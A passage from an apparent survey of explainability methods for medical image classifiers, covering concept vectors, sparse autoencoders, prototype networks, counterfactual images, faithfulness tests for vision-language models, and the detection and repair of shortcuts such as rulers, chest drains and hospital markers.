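1. The user collects photographs with rulers and random photographs without them. Thirty pictures per concept were enough in one of Kim and colleagues' experiments.
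2. The software runs both sets through the classifier and records the activations at one layer.
3. It fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the ruler side, is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each photograph x of a melanoma, it measures how the melanoma score changes when the activations move slightly along v.

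The last step is a gradient calculation:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the activations and h is the class score as a function of them. In a layer with only two activations, with gradients 0.5 and −0.2 and v = (0.6, 0.8), S would be 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so shifting the activations slightly in the "ruler" direction would raise the score. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images for which S is positive.

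Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and keep the concept only if the TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. The TCAV score does not reflect the size of S, so a concept that slightly raises every melanoma score gets the same 1.0 as one that determines the result in every case. S is also a gradient, so it has the same flat-score problem as the input gradient. A ruler that has already raised the melanoma score to its maximum will seem not to matter.

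Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a problem where they roughly knew the answer. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each on a set with a different share of wrong captions. If a network still recognised cabs without captions, it must have been using the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this check. Fifty people also looked at attribution maps of two of the networks and judged whether the caption or the picture mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

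The method also pointed to a possible source of error in a network that grades eye damage from diabetes from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in the third step. A linear classifier finds the direction that best separates images with the concept from those without it, which may not be the direction of the concept itself. Suppose one activation responds to rulers and to overall brightness, and another responds to brightness alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the cleanest separation, so the fitted vector points along (1, −1). But adding a ruler to a photograph changes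 only the first activation, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). A TCAV score computed along the fitted vector would partly measure sensitivity to brightness. The paper recommends Pattern-CAVs, which estimate how the activations change when the concept is present. For a yes-or-no concept, this means subtracting the average activations without the concept from the average with it.

A good vector can also search a collection. Pahde and colleagues compute

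s = v · a(x)

for every image, have people inspect the images with the highest values, correct the labels and fit the vector again. Layer-wise relevance propagation can then trace s back to the pixels, which gives a heatmap of the ruler itself. This worked for rulers, plasters and pacemakers, and later sections describe audits that rely on it. It cannot outline a slight colour shift between scanners, which has no location. Some concepts are also hard to pull apart, such as the colour patterns of a lesion and natural variation in skin tone.

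### Sparse autoencoders

Concept vectors only test concepts that somebody thought of. One could look instead at what each activation responds to, but single activations often respond to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing without any labels. It is a small second network that rewrites a list of activations x, of length d, as a much longer list f, of length n, in which nearly every entry is zero:

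f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c

Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make ‖x − x̂‖² small while allowing only a few non-zero entries. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each tends to specialise, and developers call them features. *PSF-Med* (2026) applied an autoencoder with about 16,000 features to MedGemma, Google's open medical model for images and text, and around 77 were active for each piece of input.

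The features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's activations have no names. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) automated the naming. They trained autoencoders on the activations that two large image models, BiomedParse and DINOv3, produced for 909,873 slices of CT and MRI scans. For each model's 100 most consistent features, they used MedGemma to describe each feature from images that strongly activated it. A separate run of MedGemma then picked the correct description out of five for 70 of the BiomedParse features and 83 of the DINOv3 features, where chance would give 20 for each model. The descriptions named the type of scan, the imaging plane, the anatomy and the patient's demographics.

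No radiologist checked these names, and the scans showed normal anatomy, so the result provides little evidence about diseases. Wesp and colleagues also tested a version of BiomedParse with random weights as a control. The autoencoders' reconstructions captured up to 91.5% of the variation in its activations, compared with 94.1% for the real model, even though the random model's activations were of little use for recognising anatomy. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the features are meaningful.

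*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) found features in a mammography model that often lined up with the masses and suspicious calcifications marked in the images, as well as several confounding factors that influenced the model's decisions. A feature that lines up with a mass may still have no effect on the score. A developer can test this by subtracting the feature's contribution from the activations and running the rest of the network again.

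### Concept bottlenecks and prototypes

A developer who is willing to train a new classifier can build the concepts in. A concept bottleneck first rates a fixed list of findings and then computes the class score from the ratings alone:

s = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + b

Here c₁ might be "narrowed joint space" and c₂ "bone spurs". A doctor who disagrees with a rating can correct it and see the score change, but somebody has to label every finding in the training images. The ratings can also encode information other than the findings they are named for. Ratings of 0.71 and 0.74 both mean "probably narrowed", but the model can learn to use the difference to encode, for example, which hospital took the film.

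Prototype networks replace named findings with examples. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019), learns a set of typical patches for each label. For a new image it finds the patch closest to each prototype, at distance d in the space of activations, and converts the distance to a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the value finite when the match is exact. The class score is a weighted sum of the similarities. Training moves each prototype onto a real patch from a training image, so the network can show which part of the film resembles which part of a training image.

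The reader still has to guess in what respect the two patches are alike. The network may match them by texture while a radiologist sees a similar shape. An attacker can also falsify the display. PIP-Net, from Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), is designed to bring the network's and the reader's judgements of similarity closer together. It is trained on pairs of altered copies of one image, for example with shifted colours, to assign matching patches to the same prototype. Its final layer uses few prototypes and no negative weights, so the result can be read like a score sheet. If an image contains none of the prototypes, every class score stays near zero.

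Researchers disagree about whether such designs reduce accuracy, and the measurements are mixed. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), compared bottlenecks with ordinary networks on two tasks. In grading knee arthritis from X-rays, the typical error was 0.42 of a grade with the bottleneck and 0.44 without it. In identifying bird species, the bottleneck was wrong for about 20% of photographs and the ordinary network for 17.5%. Chen and colleagues reported that ProtoPNet lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on birds. Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), called the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth and urged developers to use interpretable models where the stakes are high.

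The knee result suggests that a bottleneck loses little when its concepts resemble the findings doctors use to define the diagnosis, as they do for the arthritis grade. Tasks whose useful evidence has no agreed names should lose more. Wesp and colleagues' newer figures fit this. With only ten sparse features, anatomy classifiers kept 87.8% of the AUC they reached with BiomedParse's full activations, a fall from 0.907 to about 0.80. The percentage makes this loss look smaller than it is, because random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would still keep 55%.

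### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image answers a different question: what would have to change in this film for the classifier to change its output? Searching for the smallest change to the pixels doesn't work, because it usually finds an adversarial perturbation, which means nothing to a doctor. Developers therefore search among realistic images only. They use a generator G, a model that turns a short list of numbers z into an image, and start from the list z₀ that reproduces the patient's film. Then they look for the z that minimises

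loss(f(G(z)), target) + λ‖z − z₀‖²

The first term is small when the classifier f gives the target output, such as "no pneumonia", and the second keeps the new image close to the original. Newer versions use diffusion models, which add noise to the original image and then remove it in many steps. The classifier's gradient steers each of these steps towards the target.

The main danger is that the generator changes more than the feature in question, because it has learned which features occur together in its training images, including spurious ones. If most films with pneumonia carried a metal tag, a generator used to remove the pneumonia may also erase the tag. The classifier's output changes, and a radiologist looking at the lung concludes that the classifier responded to the lung. Two checks help. One is to generate the film from z₀ without any change, since differences between that copy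 and the original come from the generator alone. The other is to undo the visible changes one at a time, for example by restoring the tag while leaving the lung clear, to see which of them affects the score.

### Ranking the training images

An explanation can also point to the past cases that taught the classifier its answer. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated how the error on a test film t would change if a training film z counted slightly more:

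I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the training error on a film, ∇L is how that error changes with each weight in the network, and H is a table of second derivatives for how the weights jointly affect the error. A negative value means that the training film helped. If the most helpful films for a wrong "pneumonia" answer all carry the tag, the developer has good reason to investigate the tag. A film that harms many correct answers may be mislabeled.

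For the pneumonia network with its seven million weights, H would have nearly 50 trillion entries, one for each pair of weights, so the software has to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at the bottom of a smooth valley in the loss, which is rarely true of deep networks. Another method, which needs less computation, saves the network at several points during training and adds up the products ∇L(t) · ∇L(z). Retraining without the top-ranked films tests the ranking directly but takes a lot of computation.

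### Written reasons

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text, so they can write out a reason for their answer. One part of the model turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a connecting layer converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the reply one word or part of a word at a time, each depending on the image, the question and the text so far. The reason may come before the answer, as step-by-step reasoning, or after it. In both cases, the model has learned from human text what a medical reason looks like, and ordinary training doesn't check whether the reason matches the calculation that produced the answer.

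A written reason is faithful only if the image influences the reason and the reason influences the answer. Researchers have tested the first condition by removing the image.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from diagnostic quizzes in two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. Because the text often reveals the diagnosis, they also selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the images and 37.7% without them, where chance is 20%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without them, mostly because it refused to answer, which is the better behaviour when the image is missing.

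*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models of late 2025 described details of images that nobody had supplied, without any sign of doubt, in more than 60% of cases on average. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing images, its diagnoses were heavily skewed towards disease, including melanoma and heart attacks. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. It outscored every leading model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. A convincing description of an X-ray is therefore not evidence that the model used the image.

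A model that scores well without an image may still use the image when it has one. Swapping the image tests this more directly. Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each picture with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, so it often failed to follow the new picture, though some of the new pictures may have been harder to read. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, replaced each image with the most similar one that had a different correct answer. The accuracy of four smaller models fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. Part of that gap may come from the pictures, since chest X-rays look much more alike than everyday photographs do. But that similarity does not easily explain why one model with extra training on medical images scored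 58.8% with the image and 54.8% with none.

For the second link, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, changed one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, such as "left" to "right", and had the model continue from the edited text. If the reasoning drives the answer, the answer should change to match. It did in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med, an open medical model, and 61.6% for MedGemma. When the same edited text was presented as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%, so the result depends a good deal on how the test is done. Both models were least likely to follow edits that swapped left and right, which is worrying in medicine.

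These results suggest that the answer usually follows from the written reason, but that the reason may describe something that isn't in the image. Bhowal and colleagues found that both models relied on the text even more when a plain grey picture replaced the scan. Wu, Yang and colleagues report in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) that reasoning first often produces worse answers to medical image questions than answering directly.

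How firmly a model holds to an answer may not reveal whether its reasons are invented. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested 60 questions from the Italian state medical examination and found no sign that answers were easier to overturn when the image was blank. A false claim that others disagreed reversed 94.4% of answers given with the real image and 98.1% of those given with a blank one. The model's internal activations may be more informative. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) took questions that MedGemma had answered confidently and correctly, then blurred the images or added noise until it was no longer reliable. Depending on the dataset and the type of damage, it still gave a diagnosis in 16% to 100% of cases, although it could have declined. A linear classifier could predict from its activations whether it would answer or decline, with an AUC of at least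 0.895, but this does not show whether the model has good grounds for answering.

### Treating an explanation as a hypothesis

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, argue that a heatmap is a measurement and not yet an explanation. They define an explanation as a hypothesis in ordinary language about what a model does, which someone can use to predict the model's output on a stated kind of image. For example, the hypothesis that a cow-and-camel classifier tells meadows from deserts explains why it fails on a cow in the sand, and anyone can test that hypothesis with more pictures. It shouldn't matter whether a famous pathologist, a student or a language model proposed the hypothesis.

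They tried this on a model that estimates the risk from colorectal cancer in patches of stained tissue. Earlier analyses suggested that aggressive tumour and invasion of fat raise the score, while healthier-looking tissue and an organised immune response lower it. Schirris and colleagues slid the patch across the slide so that one feature at a time came into view. Fat cells mingling with tumour raised the score, as predicted. But healthy glands raised it too, and immune cells raised it in some places and lowered it in others. So the explanation was partly wrong, which a stack of heatmaps would not have revealed. (Sliding the patch also pushes tissue out at the other side, so each test changes a little more than the feature of interest.)

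Explanations were scored by having GPT-4o describe each patch in words and then predict the risk model's output from the description and the explanation.

| Explanation given to GPT-4o | AUC, all 132 patches | AUC, 29 patches with the most extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells raise it, tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise it, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
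| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The reversed explanation did worse than chance, which shows that GPT-4o followed the instructions rather than relying on its own knowledge of cancer. However, the detailed explanation did no better than the one-line version, and a score of 0.62 indicates weak prediction. The test cannot yet show which of two sensible explanations is better.

Researchers who study language models call a similar measure simulatability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines it as a difference:

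gain = accuracy in predicting the model's outputs with explanations − accuracy without them

In *ConSim* (2025), a language model stands in for the person who receives the explanation. It sees examples with the classifier's outputs, then predicts the outputs for new examples. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated this with text classifiers and found that the explanations changed the predictions little, because the language model could often work out the correct label by itself and an accurate classifier usually gives that label. When the label names were hidden, the best-scoring "explanation" merely revealed which hidden label was which. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and testing on more cases that the classifier gets wrong.

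The same advice applies to images. The explanation "the score rises with signs of pneumonia" would predict the tag classifier's output well on films from its own two hospitals, where the tag and the disease occur together. Only films in which one appears without the other, such as a healthy chest with a tag, can show that the explanation is false.

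## How explanations are used to find shortcuts in medical classifiers

Researchers have found shortcuts by testing classifiers on images from other hospitals, by comparing their accuracy on images with and without a suspected signal, and by examining explanations. The first two methods show how much harm a shortcut does, but they require outside images or labels for the signal. Explanations work on the images a developer already has and can point to a signal that nobody suspected. In the best-known cases, however, they mostly helped identify the signal after one of the other methods had revealed a fault.

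### Documented cases

In the 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, the pneumonia classifiers lost accuracy on X-rays from an outside hospital network. Heatmaps then highlighted the metal token in the corner. A separate experiment, in which a neural network identified the hospital from small areas of the X-ray, showed that nearly every part of the image contained information about its source. Cropping out the corner would therefore not have removed the shortcut, although the heatmaps alone would have suggested that it was enough.

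Classifiers for COVID-19 had the same problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, examined classifiers whose training films of infected and uninfected patients came from different sources. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease, including the text and left/right markers that technicians put on a film. The classifiers looked accurate on held-out films from the same sources, but external tests again showed that they failed at new hospitals. Attribution maps highlighted the markers, which suggested a cause.

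Chest drains are a harder shortcut to catch because hospitals everywhere use them to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) found this shortcut by labelling the drains in a public collection of chest X-rays and measuring a pneumothorax classifier separately on patients with and without one. Its AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Performance on patients without a drain matters most, because those with one have already been diagnosed. The comparison needed no heatmap, but the researchers had to think of drains as a possible shortcut before they could test for it.

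*Association between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) compares a classifier's results on images of the same 107 harmless moles with and without the ink that surgeons use to mark lesions. The classifier correctly cleared 84.1% of the unmarked moles but only 45.8% of the marked ones, so the ink caused about 41 extra false alarms. Using the same moles makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary subgroup comparison, where the patients may differ in other ways.

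In ISIC2019, a public collection of skin images, colourful band-aids appear mostly beside harmless lesions, while rulers and ink appear beside malignant ones. A classifier that learns these associations may give a melanoma next to a band-aid too low a malignancy score.

### Sorting thousands of attribution maps

Someone who checks only a few heatmaps can easily miss a shortcut, so Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in 2019. It automatically groups the heatmaps from a whole image collection, leaving a person to inspect only the groups. It revealed that one classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark.

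Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, set out the procedure:

1. The software computes an attribution map for every image, usually by layer-wise relevance propagation, and may shrink the maps to reduce noise.
2. It measures how similar each pair of maps hᵢ and hⱼ is, with sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), and sets the similarity to zero unless the maps are near neighbours.
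3. It puts the similarities in a table S and computes L = I − D⁻¹S, where D contains each map's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each map a short list of coordinates.
4. An ordinary clustering algorithm groups the maps by these coordinates, and a person looks at the images in each group.

With σ = 1, two maps at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and two at distance 3 have a similarity of 0.01. The third step places maps close together when a chain of strong similarities connects them, even if the first and last maps in the chain look different. Delzer and Bender demonstrate this on images of handwritten zeros. In the training data, half the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The maps fall into two clusters, one for zeros that the classifier recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

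Developers need to run the analysis on one label at a time. Otherwise the clusters may simply reproduce the labels, since a classifier naturally uses different evidence for melanomas and moles.

When SpRAy compares relevance maps pixel by pixel, it can miss shortcuts that vary in position, because it treats two maps as similar only if they highlight the same places. Pahde and colleagues applied it to a melanoma classifier trained on ISIC2019. It found a cluster of images with a black circle around the lesion, which comes from the microscope and is always in about the same position. It found no cluster for rulers, which can lie anywhere and at any angle. They then clustered the images by how much relevance each learned pattern in a later layer received, regardless of where in the image the pattern occurred. This produced a separate cluster of images with rulers.

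Researchers can also use the same numbers to group the learned patterns instead of the images. Patterns that the classifier uses on the same images are grouped together, and a small group far from the rest is worth inspecting. In the melanoma classifier, Pahde and colleagues found such groups for rulers and for a bluish tint. Another technique, which compares what each pattern responds to, also revealed rulers, as well as white hair.

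All these searches look for outliers, so they work best on signals that affect a minority of images. A shortcut that the classifier uses nearly all the time may look like normal behaviour. When Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to images of diseased bowels, the timestamp did not clearly stand out. They had more success with a method that describes the classifier's typical strategies and lets a person judge whether each one makes sense. An outlier may also be a rare but valid medical sign, and the software cannot distinguish such a sign from a shortcut.

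### From a suspicious cluster to a repaired classifier

If a cluster contains thirty melanoma images with rulers, the developer knows to look for rulers, but not how many other images have them or how to stop the classifier from using them. Reveal2Revise, which Pahde and colleagues reviewed and extended, is a four-step procedure for finding and correcting such shortcuts. Developers find a suspicious pattern, represent it as a direction in the classifier's activations, change the classifier so that it relies less on that direction, and test it again. They repeat the cycle if the test or a new search reveals another shortcut.

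The direction is a concept activation vector v, fitted to the images from the suspicious cluster. Developers then use it to search the collection as described earlier, with the projection v · a(x) as each image's bias score.

Pahde and colleagues tested the procedure on three image datasets and one dataset of heart recordings (ECGs). The images already contained spurious signals, and the team added artificial ones to some examples of a single label so that they knew what the procedure should find.

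| Collection | Task | Signals already present | Signal added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | Melanoma | Band-aids, rulers, ink | Black circle |
| HyperKvasir | Abnormalities of the digestive tract | Insertion tubes | Timestamp |
| CheXpert | Enlarged heart | Pacemakers | Extra brightness |
| PTB-XL | Heart disease in ECGs | None studied | Static noise in one lead |

Every signal considered was detected by at least one search method, but no method detected them all. The bias score generally separated affected images from clean ones better than the best single activation did. It also exposed labeling errors, as some of the highest-scoring images contained rulers or pacemakers that annotators had recorded as absent.

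The choice of layer made a big difference. Vectors from late layers found pacemakers that vectors from early layers missed. The best layer for locating a signal within an image was sometimes different from the best layer for detecting it. A developer therefore needs some correctly labelled images to choose the layer, so the method saves less labour.

A high bias score shows that the signal is present, but not that the classifier relied on it. Pahde and colleagues therefore also describe a version that uses relevance for a chosen label instead of activations. This version can distinguish when a feature is spurious for one diagnosis from when the same feature is a valid sign of another.

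### Altering or hiding parts of the image

Clustering groups images that the classifier treats alike, but a person still has to work out what they have in common. That can be difficult when the signal is a slight change in colour. Counterfactual images make such a change visible by exaggerating it. In *Auditing the Inference Processes of Medical-Image Classifiers by Leveraging Generative AI and the Expertise of Physicians*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. A generative model altered skin images until a classifier's output changed, and dermatologists described the medically meaningful differences.

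The classifiers responded to patterns of pigment within the lesion, as dermatologists do. They also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which would be hard to show with a heatmap. The audit sensibly uses the generator to find which features change the score and has doctors judge whether they should. But the generator may still change several features at once, as with any counterfactual image.

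A cruder test is to hide the anatomy that a diagnosis should depend on. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained and tested classifiers on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina with the clinically relevant region masked. On PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, every classifier they trained did better than chance whatever they masked. Classifiers trained on whole X-rays did better on X-rays without the relevant region than on X-rays showing only that region.

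Testing a classifier on films with the lungs masked out takes little compute and requires no guess about the spurious signal. However, a classifier that still works on these films may be using medically meaningful information, because some diseases leave signs outside the lungs, such as an enlarged heart, and a mask that closely follows the lungs reveals their shape. Good performance on masked films is a reason to investigate further, for example by clustering the attribution maps of those films.

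### Comparing a diagnostic classifier with one that predicts sex

People cannot see some spurious signals even when a heatmap highlights them. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray or brain scan, but a radiologist who sees a bright patch in the heatmap cannot tell whether the classifier detected disease there or information about sex. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with OSCAR, a method that compares the attribution maps of three classifiers.

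In the chest X-ray experiment, the classifier being audited detects fluid around the lungs. Of its 10,000 training films, 4,975 showed women with fluid, 4,975 showed men without it, and only 50 showed men with fluid or women without it. A second classifier learned the same task from films in which fluid was equally common in both sexes. A third learned to predict sex from these balanced films.

The software divides each Grad-CAM map into small squares, ranks the squares from most to least important, and takes the median rank of each square over the test films. Each classifier now has one list of ranks, R. The audited classifier and the sex classifier might agree simply because both use the middle of the chest. OSCAR therefore predicts both lists from the balanced classifier's list by linear regression and correlates the parts that the regression fails to explain:

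ρ = corr(R_audited − R̂_audited, R_sex − R̂_sex)

The hats mark the predicted ranks. A ρ near 1 means the audited classifier differs from the balanced one in the same places as the sex classifier does.

ρ was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design, depending on how the software divided the image, and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. ρ fell towards zero as Achara and colleagues added films that broke the pattern, up to 40% of the training set. In brain scans with a skew between Alzheimer's disease and sex, ρ was 0.89.

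They also tested a common alternative, checking whether a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the network's activations. The classifier's AUC was 0.924 for the most skewed network and 0.909 for the balanced one, even though the balanced network was much more accurate on its worst-served group of patients. Both networks' activations contained information about sex, so this check barely distinguishes the network that relied on it. Any audit that only looks for a signal in the activations has the same problem.

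The high correlations are weaker evidence for OSCAR than they appear. Its significance test shuffles the squares as if they were independent, but a Grad-CAM map from these networks is enlarged from a much coarser grid, so neighbouring squares carry nearly the same information. The method also needs the sex of every patient and enough films to train a balanced classifier. A developer with that data can detect the harm more directly by measuring accuracy separately for men and women with and without the disease. OSCAR adds a map of where the shortcut lies, but for chest X-rays that map was diffuse.

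An average over the whole collection may also hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes the maps for each image and clusters them, much as SpRAy does with ordinary heatmaps. It found several distinct patterns with different error rates within a single collection, so reviewers could concentrate on a subset of images that contained a large share of the classifier's mistakes.

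### Searching inside the network

Researchers have also tried to find the component of a network that implements a shortcut. A vision transformer computes many sets of attention weights, each in a separate component called a head. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined all 144 heads of a widely used transformer on 200 chest films. On the first film they looked at, the one head that stood out put 34.6% of its attention on a corner patch that contained text, when an even spread would have given each patch about 0.5%.

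In 123 of the 200 films, this head put more than twice as much attention on the top-left corner as on the centre. To find out whether the text was responsible, Muhumuza and Kalenzi filled in the corner with texture from its surroundings. Attention to the lungs then rose by 52% on average in the 123 affected films and hardly changed in the others. They found heads with similar behaviour in two other transformers.

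This is good evidence of where the head's attention goes, but not good evidence that any diagnosis depends on it. In a transformer trained to classify chest films, switching the head off changed the top label for 4.9% of the affected films and 5.2% of the others. Switching off three suspicious heads changed the label for 9.8% of the affected films and 11.7% of the others. If these heads drove a shortcut based on the text, the label should have changed more often for the affected films.

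Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network hold the same information, so removing three heads isn't enough. That is possible, but the result would be the same if the classifier ignored the text. Erasing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would test this directly, but they report only the effect on attention. They also found the head in a transformer trained on everyday photographs, before it had seen any X-rays. The head may therefore respond to strong local contrast, which lettering on a dark film provides.

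They warn that further training on X-rays may entrench the behaviour. The share of affected films rose by two films out of 200, from 61.5% to 62.5%, while the average ratio of corner to lung attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2. These figures show that the behaviour persisted, but they are weak evidence that it grew stronger.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, automated a different part of the search, judging whether a feature makes medical sense. They returned to chest drains, using 576 training films with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. A sparse autoencoder split the activations of an X-ray model into 12,288 features. The software kept the 120 that best separated the two groups, and Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 described each one and scored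 how spurious it was from 0 to 10.

Nobody told the language model which films contained drains. It gave 24 features a score of at least 8 when asked for tubes and lines, and 38 when asked more generally for anything that was not evidence of a collapsed lung. The second list included drains, heart monitor electrodes, text printed on the film and the film's black border. The general question produced more candidates because it did not specify what kind of shortcut to look for.

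Fel and colleagues then used the high-scoring features to train a classifier that relied less on them. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of disease and drain, was 33.3% after ordinary training on the confounded films and 56.0% after training on balanced films. Several versions of the new classifier matched or exceeded 56.0%. This is promising, but 56.0% is far from clinically useful, and each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so one film changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

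The process also needed more human labelling than their term "autonomous" suggests. They located the spurious direction using 600 films, with equal numbers from each combination of disease and drain, and chose the repair's settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Both steps require drain labels, which a developer unaware of the drain problem would not have.

### Removing a shortcut

The simplest repair is to change the training data, for example by adding films of untreated collapsed lungs, and retrain the classifier. If such films are scarce, developers can give more weight to the few they have. They can also train the classifier further with a penalty whenever its score is sensitive to the marked area of the image or to the concept direction. Penalising sensitivity to an area does not work for a signal such as brightness, which has no specific area to mark.

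A cheaper method edits the activations of the finished classifier. Delzer and Bender give the formula, which for a direction v of length 1 amounts to

a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

Here a is an image's activations and z is the average activations of images without the signal. If v = (1, 0) is the ruler direction, a = (5, 2) and z = (1, 3), then the corrected activations are a′ = (1, 2). The ruler activation drops from 5 to 1, the average for images without a ruler, and the other activation stays at 2.

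The example is simple because the two activations are independent. If the ruler direction overlaps with the direction for an irregular border, the edit also removes part of the border signal from every image, including those without a ruler. A "reactive" version reduces this damage by editing only the images that seem to contain a ruler.

Pahde and colleagues tested the reactive version on the artificial signals by comparing accuracy on clean images with accuracy on images where they had inserted the signal regardless of label, so that it no longer predicted the label.

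| Collection and signal | Accuracy on clean images after repair | Accuracy with the signal inserted |
|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, black circle | 87% | 60% |
| HyperKvasir, timestamp | 97% | 92% |
| CheXpert, brightness | 81% | 76% |

They report that all the methods they tried raised accuracy on the altered images. The reactive version nearly removed the effect of the timestamp and the brightness, but inserting the circle still lowered the repaired melanoma classifier's accuracy by 27 percentage points. Some of that drop could come from the circle covering useful parts of the image.

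Repair without further training was less successful on the chest X-rays that Achara and colleagues studied. The team reduced the influence of image regions that OSCAR linked to sex and increased that of regions it linked to the disease. Worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for the other. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair, the same technique raised worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8% for one network. A single map of regions suits faces much better because hair is in much the same place in every portrait, whereas the position of fluid around the lungs varies from patient to patient.

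Further training can also undo a repair. Delzer and Bender warn that the layers before the edit must stay fixed, because otherwise they may learn to represent the signal in a new direction that the edit misses. Fel and colleagues observed this shift in a classifier that identified birds by their background. When they penalised one fixed direction, the background information moved to another. When they recomputed the direction every 50 training steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%.

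Such results depend heavily on how much the test conditions favour the repair methods. Developers often test their methods on datasets with many counterexamples to the shortcut, and some independent benchmarks have found that ordinary training works at least as well as the repair methods. Delzer and Bender therefore recreated the conditions of a typical medical project, with little data and a very strong spurious signal that also appeared in the validation images. They compared five repair methods, three of which use explanations.

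The explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It generates counterfactual images and adds them to the training data to break the link between the signal and the label. It was the only one of the five methods that did not require signal labels, which mark the training images that contain the signal. Delzer and Bender tested the other four both with correct signal labels and with signal labels from SpRAy. They found that SpRAy performed poorly when the signal was complex or when very few images broke the pattern.

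Having too few counterexamples also makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose a hospital has 500 validation films, 250 of which show a collapsed lung, and only five of those 250 are from patients without a chest drain. One more correct answer among the five raises that group's accuracy by 20 percentage points. A developer who tries many settings and keeps the best may therefore pick one that did well by chance. Delzer and Bender found that the shortage of counterexamples made it unreliable to choose either settings or classifiers this way.

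## Tests of whether explanations reveal what a classifier relies on

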